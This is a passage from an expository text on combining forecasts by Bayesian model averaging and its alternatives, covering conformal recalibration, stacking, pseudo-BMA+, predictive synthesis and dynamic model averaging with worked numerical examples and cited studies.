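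With 99 past observations and a new one, the forecaster rejects a value if its score is among the ten lowest of the 100. The method works if the observations are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. The true outcome is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the forecaster rejects it 10% of the time. Bhagwat and colleagues show that, with n past observations, the coverage is at least 90% and, if no two scores are equal, at most 90% + 1/(n + 1). This holds for any sample size, even if all the models are wrong and the weights have collapsed. The coverage is an average over repeated samples, so it may be too low for some kinds of cases and too high for others.

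The size of the prediction sets depends on the candidate models. If the true model is among them, the sets' average size approaches the smallest possible as the amount of data grows. If it isn't, the weight moves to the candidate closest to the truth, and the sets are nearly as small as possible only if that candidate approximates the truth well.

Bhagwat and colleagues tested the method on house prices in California, using samples of 50 to 150 districts and four regressions with two predictors each. The conformal sets had coverage close to the 80% target, while ordinary Bayesian intervals had coverage above it in almost all cases. With 150 districts, the combined conformal intervals were the shortest. The extra computation took a fraction of a second.

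The coverage guarantee requires exchangeable data, such as the randomly chosen districts in these tests. It does not apply to most economic forecasts. Quarterly inflation, for example, is not exchangeable, because neighbouring quarters resemble each other and the economy changes over time. For such data, Wu and Griffin mention *adaptive conformal inference*, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021. This method adjusts the stated miss rate of the next interval according to whether the last one contained the outcome. With a target of 10% misses and a step size of 0.02, a miss lowers the stated miss rate from 10% to 8.2%, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it to 10.2%.

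This rule keeps the long-run miss rate near its target whatever the dependence in the data, and a forecaster can apply it to BMA intervals without changing the models or the weights. But with these settings, the average miss rate is guaranteed to be within 4.6 percentage points of the target only after 1,000 forecasts, which is 250 years of quarterly data. Coverage can also be poor during a recession and still be right on average. The method corrects one interval at a time, not the whole predictive density.

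## What to do when none of the candidate models is right

Recalibration can correct the width of a BMA forecast, but it can't fix bad weights, such as when BMA puts nearly all the weight on one wrong model even though a mixture of several would forecast better.

### Convergence on the nearest model

The model that wins is the one with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth. If f is the true density of the next outcome and q is a model's predictive density, the divergence is

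D(f, q) = ∫ f(z) log [f(z) / q(z)] dz.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from f is the amount by which the expected log score of q falls short of that of f. A log marginal likelihood is a sum of log scores, so the log odds between two models grow each period, on average, by the difference between their divergences.

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues give a simple example in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017). The data come from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1. The eight candidates are normal distributions with the same standard deviation and whole-number means from 1 to 8. Each candidate's divergence from the true distribution is half the squared distance between their means, which is 0.08 for the candidate at 3 and 0.18 for the one at 4. The log odds in favour of the candidate at 3 over the one at 4 therefore grow by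 0.10 per observation on average, and after 200 observations the odds are typically about 500 million to 1.

BMA therefore ends up with an expected log score of −1.50. The best linear pool, with weights of about 0.62 on the candidate at 3 and 0.38 on the one at 4, scores −1.43. The true density scores −1.42, so the pool achieves most of the possible improvement over BMA.

### A truth that is half one model and half the other

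Suppose a coin toss decides which model inflation follows each quarter. After heads, it follows model A, a bell curve with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. After tails, it follows model B, with a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

| Forecast | Expected log score | Divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | −2.73 | 0.86 |
| B alone | −2.13 | 0.26 |
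| Half A, half B | −1.87 | 0 |

B is closer to the truth because its density is wider, so outcomes far from its centre reduce its log score less. The log odds in its favour grow by 0.60 per quarter on average, which gives an average of 60 after 100 quarters. That total typically varies by about 28 in either direction, so B has a weight above 0.99 in about 98% of samples. The equal mixture would typically give the outcomes a density 29% higher than B does, but BMA moves away from equal weights as the data accumulate.

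This happens because BMA, unlike ensemble BMA, assumes that one model generated the whole record.

### Two equally wrong models

If B also had a standard deviation of 1 point, the two models would be equally far from the truth. Each would have an expected log score of −2.42, compared with −1.76 for the equal mixture. The log odds would have no trend, but each quarter would still move them up or down by about 2.8. After 100 quarters, one model would have a weight above 0.99 in about 87% of samples, and it would be equally likely to be A or B.

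Such misleading certainty is rare when one of the models is true. If A is true, the average of p(y | B)/p(y | A) over datasets drawn from A is ∫ p(y | B) dy, which is 1. Because the ratio is never negative, it can reach 99 in at most 1 in 99 datasets. This limit doesn't apply when both models are wrong, and in the example the ratio reaches 99 in about 44% of datasets.

The *Bayes factor* is the ratio of two marginal likelihoods. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, credit Yang and Zhu (2018) with showing that the log Bayes factor behaves like a random walk in large samples when the models are equally wrong.

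Oelrich and colleagues looked for the same instability in Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters's well-known model of the US economy, which describes seven economic series. Smets and Wouters had compared their basic version with eight variants that fix certain parameters. Their marginal likelihoods imply a probability of 0.99 for one variant and 0.01 for the basic version. Oelrich and colleagues created 1,000 artificial datasets by drawing blocks of consecutive quarters from the original data, and recomputed the probabilities for each. In 35% of the datasets some model had a probability above 0.99, and five different models did so at least once.

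A forecaster who relies on a weight of 0.99 would want to know that a similar dataset could have produced the same weight for a rival model, even though a Bayesian could correctly point out that a posterior probability describes the data that occurred, not other data that might have. Smets and Wouters continued with the basic version.

#### What makes the weights unstable

For two regressions with the g-prior and the same known error variance σ², Oelrich and colleagues derive the variance of the log Bayes factor across samples:

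r × ‖m₁ − m₂‖²/σ² + ½ r² × ‖H₁ − H₂‖².

Here r is the true error variance divided by σ². The vectors m₁ and m₂ are the fitted values each model would give if the data had no noise, and ‖m₁ − m₂‖² is the sum of the squared differences between them. H₁ and H₂ are the matrices that turn the data into each model's fitted values, and ‖H₁ − H₂‖² measures how much flexibility the models do not share.

Suppose there are 100 observations, each model has one predictor, the predictors are unrelated, and the models' fitted values typically differ by half of σ. With a large φ and r = 1, the variance of the log odds is 25 + 1 = 26. The standard deviation is 5.1, so chance alone typically changes the odds by a factor of about 160. If the true error variance is twice what the models assume, the factor is about 1,500.

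Shrinkage helps because the fitted values and the matrices are both proportional to φ/(1 + φ). Setting φ to 1 cuts the variance to a quarter and the typical factor to 13. The formula also suggests that averaging over many overlapping regressions is safer than averaging over a few very different models, because overlapping regressions share most of their flexibility.

### Averaging the weights over resampled data

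One repair is to average the weights over many artificial datasets. In *Robust and Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, Huggins (2020) and J. W. Miller call this a *bagged posterior*. The forecaster draws B new datasets from the original one, computes the posterior model probabilities for each and takes their average:

wᵢ = (1/B) Σ P(Mᵢ | dataset b), summed over b = 1, …, B.

In the example with two equally wrong models, the log odds in the resampled datasets vary around the original log odds with a standard deviation of about 28, so the bagged weight is roughly the share of resampled datasets that favour model A. Over repeated samples, this weight is spread evenly between 0 and 1. One model therefore gets a weight above 0.99 in only about 2% of samples, compared with 87% under ordinary BMA.

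When one model is closer to the truth than the other, bagging doesn't stop the weight from converging on it. In the original coin-toss example, where B is closer, a typical sample of 100 quarters gives B a bagged weight of 0.98. With a longer record, the trend in the log odds outweighs the random part, so the bagged weight approaches 1 as well. Bagging also requires a new set of marginal likelihoods for every resampled dataset, which is slow if each one must be computed by simulation.

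### Reducing the learning rate

The weight doesn't always converge on the nearest model. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) give an example in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, where the candidates were polynomial regressions of degree 0 to 50. A coin toss determined how each observation was generated. After heads, x was a random number between −1 and 1 and y was pure noise around zero, and after tails, both were exactly zero. The nearest model was therefore a flat line at zero, which was among the candidates.

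In experiments where half the points had no noise, standard Bayesian averaging overfitted with 100 observations and gave poor point forecasts. Adding data moved weight to worse models with more coefficients. The cause was the assumption that the noise level is the same at every point. Averaging many densities that are each far from the truth can produce a combined forecast that does well by log score but badly by squared error.

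Their remedy raises the likelihood to a power η, the *learning rate*:

p(θ, M | y) ∝ p(y | θ, M)^η × p(θ | M) × P(M).

Unlike the tempering described earlier, this changes the parameter estimates as well as the model weights. With a g-prior and a known error variance, the multiplier on the least-squares coefficients becomes ηφ/(1 + ηφ). When φ = 1, reducing η from 1 to 0.4 lowers the multiplier from 0.50 to 0.29.

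To choose η, Grünwald and van Ommen go through the data in order and predict each observation from the earlier ones. One version of their method, SafeBayes, scores each prediction by averaging the logarithms of the separate densities, which penalises a good average of bad models. The usual log score takes the logarithm of the averaged density, so such an average can score well. In the polynomial example, this version gave an η of about 0.4. In their experiments, SafeBayes had much smaller squared errors than standard Bayes when the models were wrong and hardly larger errors when a model was right.

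The evidence comes from simulations, and Grünwald and van Ommen do not prove that the failure continues indefinitely. The failure was also milder when they added a little noise to the noiseless points and moved them away from zero. Economic series that alternate between calm and turbulent periods also break the assumption of constant noise variance, so forecasters who care about squared error should check for this failure.

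### Choosing weights for the combination itself

Bagging and a lower learning rate still score the models one at a time. A more direct approach is to choose the weights that make the combination forecast well. For time series, John Geweke and Gianni Amisano proposed the *optimal prediction pool*, whose weights maximise

Σₜ log [Σₖ wₖ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, Mₖ)],

where the weights are non-negative and add up to one. The logarithm is outside the sum over models, so a model earns weight by doing well when the others do badly.

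Yao and colleagues extend *stacking*, which statisticians had mostly used for point forecasts, to whole predictive densities. Their weights maximise

(1/n) Σᵢ log [Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ)],

where y₋ᵢ is the data without observation i. This makes better use of a short dataset than one-step-ahead forecasts do, but it lets later observations help to predict earlier ones. For time series, the version with one-step-ahead forecasts is closer to the forecaster's real task.

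Leaving out each observation in turn would normally mean fitting every model n times. Yao and colleagues avoid this with the identity

p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, M) = 1 / E[1/p(yᵢ | θ, M)],

where E averages over the posterior from the full data. A few very large values of 1/p can dominate that average, so they replace the largest 20% with smoothed values from a fitted Pareto distribution. If the fitted tail is too heavy, they refit the model without that observation.

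#### Pseudo-BMA+

*Pseudo-BMA* is an alternative that requires less computation. It keeps the form of BMA but replaces the log marginal likelihood with the sum of the leave-one-out log scores. Its weights depend much less on the priors than BMA's do, but they also concentrate on one model. *Pseudo-BMA+* makes the weights more even by accounting for the uncertainty in the sum.

Write ℓᵢₖ for the leave-one-out log score of model k on observation i. The forecaster draws random shares a₁, …, aₙ from a Dirichlet distribution with all its parameters equal to 1, and computes

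wₖ = exp(n Σᵢ aᵢℓᵢₖ) / Σⱼ exp(n Σᵢ aᵢℓᵢⱼ).

Pseudo-BMA+ averages the model weights over many Bayesian bootstrap draws. Suppose two models have total scores of −140 and −142 over 100 observations, and the difference per observation has a standard deviation of 0.3. Pseudo-BMA gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The total difference of 2 has a standard error of 3, and pseudo-BMA+ accounts for this uncertainty by giving less extreme weights of 0.72 and 0.28.

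### How the methods compare

The table again uses the two equally wrong models, with means of 2% and 4% and 100 quarters of data. These models have no parameters to estimate, so pseudo-BMA+ and bagging give nearly the same weights.

| Method | Weight on A over repeated samples | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| BMA | Above 0.99 or below 0.01 in 87% of samples | −2.4 |
| Bagged BMA or pseudo-BMA+ | Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | −1.89 |
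| Optimal pool or stacking | 0.5, with a standard error of 0.07 | −1.76 |

Bagging recovers most of the loss because even a weight of 0.2 on the second model protects the forecast when that model is right. The example suits pools unusually well because the true distribution is a pool of the candidates.

Yao and colleagues ran a harder test in which the outcome depended weakly on 15 predictors and each of the 15 candidate regressions used only one predictor. They varied the sample size from 5 to 200 and repeated each experiment 100 times. Stacking had the best log scores overall, even in small samples. BMA beat selecting a single model, but this advantage disappeared as the sample grew.

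In another version, the first candidate used only the first predictor, the second used the first two, and so on up to all 15, so the largest model was true. BMA did much worse than stacking in the larger samples, even though it should have had the advantage with the true model among the candidates. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the vague priors on the coefficients, which penalised the larger models too heavily. BMA would find the true model with enough data, but 200 observations were too few. Stacking had trouble in very small samples, because the leave-one-out shortcut is inaccurate with fewer than about five observations per parameter.

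Stacking is also less sensitive to duplicate models. Adding copies of the bell curve centered at 4 to the eight candidates raised BMA's weight on that value and made its forecasts worse, but didn't change the stacked forecast.

The ranking was less clear in one study of rare events. Lawler and Shaby (2026), in *Bayesian model averaging of risk set probabilities*, estimated the probability that two variables both fall in a specified extreme range. They combined six models using pseudo-BMA, pseudo-BMA+ and stacking weights, and tested each method in nine simulated settings with 200 datasets each. Both versions of pseudo-BMA beat stacking in the settings with Gaussian dependence, but stacking did best in some of the others.

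Lawler and Shaby were surprised that stacking did not do better when the true model was missing from the list, and suggest that its theoretical advantage may only appear in larger samples. Each dataset had 5,000 points, but only about 250 were extreme. They also judged the methods by squared error in the estimated probabilities, whereas stacking maximises the log score. None of the weights in the study use marginal likelihoods, so it doesn't test standard BMA.

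They then applied the methods to two indices of fire danger. They estimated the chance of a day when both are extreme, using their preferred way of handling the data and a flexible model of how the indices vary together. For a station in Colorado, the estimate was 6.9 in 100,000 with pseudo-BMA, 7.9 with pseudo-BMA+ and 9.8 with stacking. For a station in California, all three gave about 7.6. No such day had occurred at either station, so we cannot tell from the data which estimate is best.

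### Bayesian predictive synthesis

No linear pool can reproduce a truth that combines the models in some way other than a weighted average, a limit that *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) also mentions. In the earlier example, one forecaster knew the effect of demand on inflation, D, and the other knew the effect of energy costs, C, but no weighted average of their densities adds the two effects.

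*Bayesian predictive synthesis*, in the form that Kenichiro McAlinn and Mike West published in 2019, can add them. It treats the models' forecasts as data for a further model. If xₖ is a value drawn from the predictive density of model k, the combined density is

p(y) = ∫ ψ(y | x₁, …, x_K) Πₖ p(xₖ | Mₖ) dx₁ … dx_K,

where ψ is the *synthesis function*, which describes how the outcome depends on the forecasts. In the dynamic version, ψ is a bell curve with mean

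ω₀ₜ + ω₁ₜx₁ + … + ω_Kₜx_K,

and every ω can drift over time. The intercept ω₀ₜ corrects a shared bias. The other weights can be negative and need not add up to one. Instead of maximising a score, the forecaster estimates the weights by Bayes' theorem from past forecasts and outcomes.

A simpler variant uses only the mean of each forecast. In the two-forecaster example, an intercept of −2 and a weight of 1 on each mean give 2 + D + C, the prediction of a forecaster who knew both effects.

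The flexibility is risky when the candidates are poor. In *A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle*, Fan, Maneesoonthorn and Song (2025) combined seven simple economic models of the pound–dollar exchange rate and tested the combined forecasts on 100 months up to June 2017. The table gives total log scores.

| Method | One month ahead | Twelve months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic synthesis | −156.4 | −145.5 |
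| Synthesis that can set weights to zero | −142.4 | −142.9 |
| Random walk with changing volatility | −140.0 | −140.3 |

Standard synthesis did worse than the random walk at all 12 horizons, from one month to a year. Letting weights switch to zero removed most of the shortfall one month ahead. These results show that unrestricted weights can add a lot of noise when there are seven weak models and a short record. They don't show whether synthesis is better than BMA, which Fan and colleagues did not include.

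### The case for keeping BMA

Steel defends BMA as a direct consequence of the rules of probability. A forecaster who accepts the candidate models and the priors doesn't have to choose the weights separately. Posterior model probabilities also give information that stacking weights cannot, such as the probability that money growth belongs in the inflation model.

Steel also values BMA's justification because it holds in samples of any size, whereas the theory for stacking concerns large samples. Each free weight estimated in a pool lowers the expected log score by roughly 1/(2n), or 0.025 with 20 observations. This loss is trivial for two very different models, compared with the gain of 0.66 in the coin-toss example, but for 20 similar models the total loss can outweigh any gain, as in the survey simulation, where fitted weights did worse than equal ones. BMA's weights stay close to the prior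 while data are scarce if the models are similar, but a few observations can make BMA overconfident if the models are very different.

When every candidate model is wrong, the best response may be to add a better one. In the original coin-toss example, the forecaster could add the equal mixture of A and B as a third candidate. The mixture gains an average of 0.26 in log score on B each quarter, so after 20 quarters the odds in its favour are typically about 160 to 1, and BMA converges on the right forecast. In the example with eight bell curves, adding a model with an unknown mean lets BMA approach the true distribution's score of −1.42, which no pool of the original eight can reach.

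Yao and colleagues recommend stacking but agree that a larger model containing the candidates as special cases would be better. A blog post with the same title as Oelrich and colleagues' paper, *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024), points out that statisticians are usually satisfied with ordinary Bayesian methods for continuous parameters, and that a list of separate models can often be embedded in a continuous family.

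Building the larger model can be difficult, and fitting it to little data may not be worthwhile. Yao and colleagues jointly estimated a mixture of three regressions from 4 to 50 observations, which took about 30 times as long as stacking and gave worse forecasts.

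## Updating the weights as new data arrive

Most forecasters need new weights every month or quarter. They can recompute the weights from all the data or from a moving window of recent data, or they can adjust the previous weights for the latest outcome while gradually discounting older evidence. These methods can give very different forecasts once the best model changes.

### Updating without forgetting

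The simplest update applies Bayes' theorem with the current weights as the prior. The forecaster multiplies each model's weight by the density it gave to the new outcome, then divides each product by their sum. In the three-model example, the forecasts were 2%, 3% and 5%, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the weights were 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. If inflation turns out to be 3.5%, the densities are 0.130, 0.352 and 0.130, and the new weights are 0.727, 0.268 and 0.005.

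Recomputing the weights from all the data gives the same answer as updating them after each outcome. The new outcome changes the log marginal likelihoods from −140, −142 and −145 to −142.04, −143.04 and −147.04, which again imply weights of 0.727, 0.268 and 0.005. A marginal likelihood is a product of one-step densities, so both methods multiply the prior by the same terms. They agree only if the prior stays fixed. If the forecaster sets φ to n, or uses a g-prior based on all the predictor values so far, each recomputation starts from a slightly different prior.

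Both methods react slowly once one model has a long lead. Suppose the 2% model has beaten the 3% model by 0.02 per quarter for 500 quarters, so that the log odds in its favour are 10. Then the economy changes and the 3% model becomes better by the same margin. The two models' weights will take another 500 quarters to become equal. Even if the 3% model's advantage is ten times as large, this takes 50 quarters, or more than 12 years. At first, an outcome with three times the density under the 3% model as under the 2% model raises the 3% model's weight only from 0.00005 to 0.00014.

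### Dynamic model averaging

*Dynamic model averaging* (DMA) speeds this up by pulling the weights towards equality before every forecast. Raftery, Kárný and Ettler (2010), in *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging*, introduced it with a forgetting factor α. (This α has nothing to do with the Dirichlet parameter of the same name.) If wₖ is the weight of model k after the last outcome, its weight in the next forecast is

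vₖ = wₖ^α / Σⱼ wⱼ^α.

The forecaster issues the linear pool with weights vₖ. When the outcome y arrives, the updated weight is

new wₖ = vₖ pₖ(y) / Σⱼ vⱼ pⱼ(y),

where pₖ(y) is the density that model k gave to y. With α at 1, this is ordinary BMA. The table shows one round with α at 0.95.

| Step | 2% model | 3% model | 5% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights after the last outcome | 0.876 | 0.118 | 0.006 |
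| Weights for the next forecast | 0.863 | 0.129 | 0.007 |
| Density given to 3.5% | 0.130 | 0.352 | 0.130 |
| Updated weights | 0.707 | 0.287 | 0.006 |

One round changes little, but the forecaster repeats the forgetting step every period. Write L for the log odds between two models and d for the difference between their latest log scores. The normalising sums cancel in the odds, so each round gives

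new L = α × old L + d.

Each update therefore multiplies the older scores by α again. In the weights for the next forecast, a score from j periods earlier is multiplied by α^j. With α = 0.95, that factor is about 0.36 for a score from 20 periods earlier. The prior model probabilities are discounted in the same way and eventually hardly matter. By contrast, tempering the whole marginal likelihood with a fixed η discounts every score equally and does not discount the prior.

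Raftery and colleagues justify the forgetting step by assuming that the right model can change from one period to the next. Specifying those changes fully would require a table of switching probabilities, with 289 entries for 17 models. They use the single forgetting factor α instead.

Their formula also adds a minimum-weight constant c to each wₖ^α before normalising, so that a highly unusual outcome can't reduce a weight to zero. They set c to 0.001 divided by the number of models. Bernaciak and Griffin (2022), in *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection in time series*, use 10⁻²⁰ and cite a finding by Yusupova and colleagues that the constant often has a critical effect on how the weights change. If there are three models, α is 1, and a model at its minimum weight starts assigning every outcome twice the density that the leading model does, its weight catches up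 with the leader's after about 11 periods with the larger constant and about 66 with the smaller.

### Noise and delay

The choice of α is a compromise between reacting to chance differences in performance and reacting late to real changes. The table uses the earlier example of a model with an average advantage of 0.02 per quarter, again assuming that the quarterly differences are independent with a standard deviation of 0.3. The last column gives the time the model's rival needs to draw level, on average, if the advantage suddenly reverses.

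| α | Total weight on past scores, in quarters | Typical odds for the better model | Chance that the better model leads | Quarters to draw level after a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 1.07 | 56% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.2 | 61% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1.5 | 66% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7.4 | 83% | 69 |
| 1, after 500 quarters | 500 | 22,000 | 93% | 500 |

With α at 0.7, the order of the models is nearly random. This does little harm to the forecast here, because the weights stay nearly equal. The harm is greater when the models are very different, as with the two equally wrong models with means of 2% and 4%, for which equal weights are best. Their log odds move up or down by about 2.8 per quarter, and with α at 0.95 one of them still has a weight above 0.99 about 60% of the time. Forgetting changes which model gets the most weight, but DMA still bases the weights on each model's recent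 record instead of optimising the mixture.

### Moving windows and forgetting

A moving window gives full weight to recent scores and none to older ones. The forecaster can add up each model's last 20 log scores, or refit every model to only the last 20 observations. Ensemble BMA takes the refitting approach, with a 25-day window. A 20-quarter window gives past scores the same total weight as DMA with α = 0.95, so a model with a steady advantage has the same average log odds under both methods.

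The window reacts faster to a reversal. The two models' weights become equal after 10 quarters, compared with 14 under DMA, and after 20 quarters the window contains no scores from the old regime. By then, the new leader has only 28% of its eventual lead under DMA. But DMA is less noisy, as the random part of its log odds has a standard deviation of 0.96, compared with 1.34 for the window. The window's weights also jump when an unusual score drops out, which can change the forecast in a quarter when nothing happened. The window also requires storing the last 20 scores, while DMA requires only the current weights.

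### Forgetting in the coefficients

A model's coefficients can go out of date as well as its weight. Raftery and colleagues therefore use a second forgetting factor, δ, inside each regression. Before each new observation, the forecaster divides the variance of the coefficient estimates by δ, which makes the estimates less certain and quicker to change. An observation from j periods ago is then weighted by δ^j in the estimates. In a model that estimates only a level, each new observation eventually moves the estimate a fraction 1 − δ of the way towards that observation, or 1% of the way when δ is 0.99. Without forgetting, the estimate would move 0.2% of the way after 500 observations.

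The effect of unemployment on inflation can then drift within one model, while α lets weight move from the unemployment model to the money-growth model. These two kinds of adjustment partly substitute for each other, because if the coefficients adapt quickly after a break, the models' forecasts recover sooner and the weights need to change less.

### Steel strips

Raftery and colleagues developed DMA for a cold rolling mill, which thins metal strips by squeezing them between rollers. They used measurements such as the rolling force and the incoming thickness to predict the strip's thickness as it left the rollers. The gauge measured this thickness only 24 samples later, at one sample every 4 cm, so the weights always lagged by 24 samples. The data were 19,058 samples from a single strip about 750 m long, and the usual tolerance was 10 microns.

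They first combined three existing regressions and then 17, which included every combination of four predictors. They set both forgetting factors to 0.99, but values between 0.97 and 0.995 gave similar results.

| Method | Mean squared error, samples 26–200 | Errors above 10 microns (of 175) | Mean squared error, later samples | Errors above 10 microns (of 18,858) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three regressions | 77.5 | 46 | 20.7 | 523 |
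| DMA, 3 models | 76.1 | 45 | 20.7 | 520 |
| DMA, 17 models | 68.9 | 42 | 20.6 | 519 |

The gain came almost entirely at the start, when DMA with 17 models had an 11% lower mean squared error than the best regression. DMA gave more weight to a simple model then, and shifted to more complex ones once there were enough data to estimate them. Later it only matched the best regression, but this is still useful because an operator would not have known in advance which regression would be best. The study reports no run with α at 1, so the benefit could have come from averaging rather than forgetting.

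In a simulation built on the same data, the true model changed at sample 12,000. The correct model had the highest weight in 69% of samples before the change and 65% after it. After the change, the newly correct model had more weight than the previously correct one in 79% of samples.

### Inflation, growth and share prices

Economists soon adopted DMA. Koop and Korobilis (2012), in *Forecasting Inflation Using Dynamic Model Averaging*, applied it to US inflation with a few fixed values of α, and Beckmann and Schüssler (2014), in *Forecasting Equity Premia using Bayesian Dynamic Model Averaging*, describe that application as a success. In a later, less favourable test, Bernaciak and Griffin combined four models of quarterly US inflation, using data from 1961 to 2014, and scored 100 forecasts. Simple averages of two or three recently successful models had a mean log score of −0.01, and the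 best single model scored −0.02. DMA did not work well, mostly because it sometimes put too much weight on one model just before that model forecast badly. All the models were also biased in the same direction at times. Bayesian predictive synthesis, which can correct such a shared bias where linear pools cannot, scored 0.06.

Weights can also vary over time without a forgetting factor. In *Forecast Accuracy and Economic Gains from Bayesian Model Averaging*, Hoogerheide, Kleijn and colleagues (2009) regressed outcomes on values drawn from each model's predictive density and let the coefficients follow a random walk. These coefficients are the weights, so they can be negative and need not add up to one. In a second version, each weight changes in some periods and stays fixed in others.

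One study combined four models of monthly returns on the S&P 500 share index and tested them on 264 months from 1987 to 2008. For each method, an imaginary investor used the forecasts to divide money between shares and bonds. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation.

| Weights | Root mean squared error (percentage points) | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
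| BMA on a growing sample | 4.500 | 0.11 |
| Regression, constant weights | 4.514 | 0.13 |
| Regression, drifting weights | 4.484 | 0.30 |
| Regression, weights that change only in some periods | 4.485 | 0.38 |

Forecast errors differed very little, and two of the four individual models, at 4.470 and 4.478, did better than any combination. The Sharpe ratios differed greatly. Part of the investor's gain over BMA came from a narrower predictive density, which made shares look less risky. The fairest comparison is with the constant-weight regression, because it used the same kind of density, and the drifting weights more than doubled its Sharpe ratio. Deducting 0.1% for transaction costs hardly changed the results.

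Hoogerheide and colleagues combined six models to make 115 quarterly forecasts of US GDP growth from 1980 to 2008. BMA on a growing sample and the regression with occasional weight changes both beat every individual model, while the constant-weight regression was the worst combination. With the occasionally changing weights, the forecast fell by about half a percentage point before the recessions of the early 1990s and 2001, which is attractive for business-cycle forecasters.

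### Learning α from past scores

A forecaster can treat α as another unknown. Beckmann and Schüssler give each value on a short list a probability. After each outcome, they multiply that probability by the density that the combination using that α gave to the outcome, then rescale. This resembles choosing φ from past performance. In the three-model example, the combined density at 3.5% is 0.158 with α at 0.95 and 0.156 with α at 1. If both values start with a probability of 0.5, the probability that α is 0.95 rises to 0.504. A single outcome contains very little information about α, so estimating it requires a long record of outcomes.

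The study used data on US share returns starting in 1927 and scored forecasts of the *equity premium*, the return on shares above the risk-free rate, for the 792 months from 1947 to 2012. Combining 12 predictors with three forgetting factors for the coefficients and three for the variance of the errors gave 36,864 models. The possible values of α were 0, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 1.

| Method | Total log score | Sharpe ratio |
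|---|---|---|
| α learned from past scores | 1402 | 0.58 |
| α fixed at 1 (BMA) | 1404 | 0.51 |
| α fixed at 0 (equal weights) | 1366 | 0.56 |
| α learned, constant error variance | 1274 | 0.53 |
| Historical mean, changing error variance | 1406 | 0.47 |

Learning α lowered the log score slightly compared with BMA. The best-supported α was 0.99 until the mid-1990s and then 1 until the financial crisis, so there was little to gain from fast-moving weights. Letting the error variance change had a much larger effect, raising the total log score by about 128. However, the historical mean with a changing variance, which uses no predictors, had the highest score.

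The investor's results look better for the flexible method, but it outperformed the historical mean only around the oil crisis of 1973 to 1975 and the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. Two short episodes in 66 years are a weak basis for expecting a gain in the next crisis.

Exchange rates seem to require faster changes. *Exchange rate predictability and dynamic Bayesian learning* (Beckmann, Koop and colleagues, 2017) used a similar data-driven approach for seven currencies against the US dollar, but switched between models instead of averaging them. On average, only about two of seven predictors were useful at a time, and these changed quickly. From 2004 to 2015, a portfolio based on the method had a Sharpe ratio of 1.16 after transaction costs, compared with 0.29 for a random walk with drift and changing volatility. The comparison tests the whole system, including the models' own changing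 coefficients and variances, so it is indirect evidence about fast-changing weights.

### Discounting the record of each α

Learning the forgetting factor α by Bayes' theorem has the same weakness as BMA. Over a long record, the probability concentrates on one value of α, and the estimate then hardly changes, even if the economy moves from a calm period to a turbulent one. When Bernaciak and Griffin weighted all past scores equally in their exchange-rate data, the chosen α settled at 0.9 and stayed there.

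Their remedy, *loss discounting*, applies forgetting to the choice of α as well. The forecaster runs DMA with 12 values of α, from 0.001 to 1, and treats the 12 combined forecasts as if they came from 12 models. Each version's weight is proportional to the exponential of its own discounted total score,

exp(s₁ + as₂ + a²s₃ + …),

where sⱼ is its log score j periods ago and a is a second forgetting factor. A version with a low α gains weight soon after a break and loses it again when the economy settles. The result is still a linear pool of the original models. The forecaster can add more layers in the same way, though each has less effect than the last, and can replace the log score with another measure, such as the return on a portfolio.

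Bernaciak and Griffin simulated a series whose level jumped between −1, 0 and 1 over about 2,000 periods. Each of the 20 forecasters assumed a level that never changed, so none was right throughout. They used the first 250 periods to choose the settings for DMA and loss discounting.

| Method | Mean log score |
|---|---|
| BMA | −4.34 |
| Dynamic predictive synthesis | −0.73 |
| Average of the best three or four recent forecasters | −0.52 |
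| DMA, α = 0.5 | −0.50 |
| Loss discounting, two layers | −0.42 |
| Loss discounting, many layers | −0.41 |

BMA settled on one forecaster and was badly wrong whenever the level moved. The low α suited DMA because the forecasters differed greatly. Assuming a level that is off by 1 lowers the log score by about 5 every period, so even a short record is enough to identify the better forecasters. For models that differ by 0.02 in log score per quarter, an α of 0.5 would give almost equal weights. Loss discounting was also much less sensitive than DMA to its remaining setting, which matters because users have to choose that setting before seeing the outcomes.

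The gain on real data was smaller. Bernaciak and Griffin forecast nine exchange rates against the dollar, using 32 models and data from 1989 to 2020. Two-layer loss discounting, with its setting chosen from the first ten years, had a mean log score of 22.15. The average of the four best recent models scored 22.10, with settings chosen in hindsight. The difference means that loss discounting gave the nine currencies' observed outcomes a joint density about 5% higher per month on average. Wu and Griffin's time-varying recalibration, described earlier, starts from pools built with these weights. In the inflation study, with only four models, loss discounting failed in the same way as DMA.

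### Weights as a hidden process

Another approach is to model directly how the weights change over time. Wu and Griffin report that Del Negro and colleagues did this in 2016 for a linear pool, which outperformed equal weights, BMA, fixed optimal weights and DMA on data available at the time. Bernaciak and Griffin describe DMA's performance in the same study as comparable, so its disadvantage was probably small.

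Luo, Kang and Luo (2025), in *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering*, give each model a hidden score x that drifts over time, and set its weight to exp(x) divided by the sum of these exponentials. The weights are then always positive and add up to one. No formula gives their posterior, so Luo and colleagues approximate it with a *particle filter*, a simulation that carries many possible sets of hidden scores, called particles, forward together. Each period has three steps:

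- Move every particle at random, according to the assumed drift.
- Multiply each particle's importance by the density that its weights gave to the new outcome.
- If a few particles have nearly all the importance, draw a new set in proportion to importance, so that good particles are copied and poor ones disappear.

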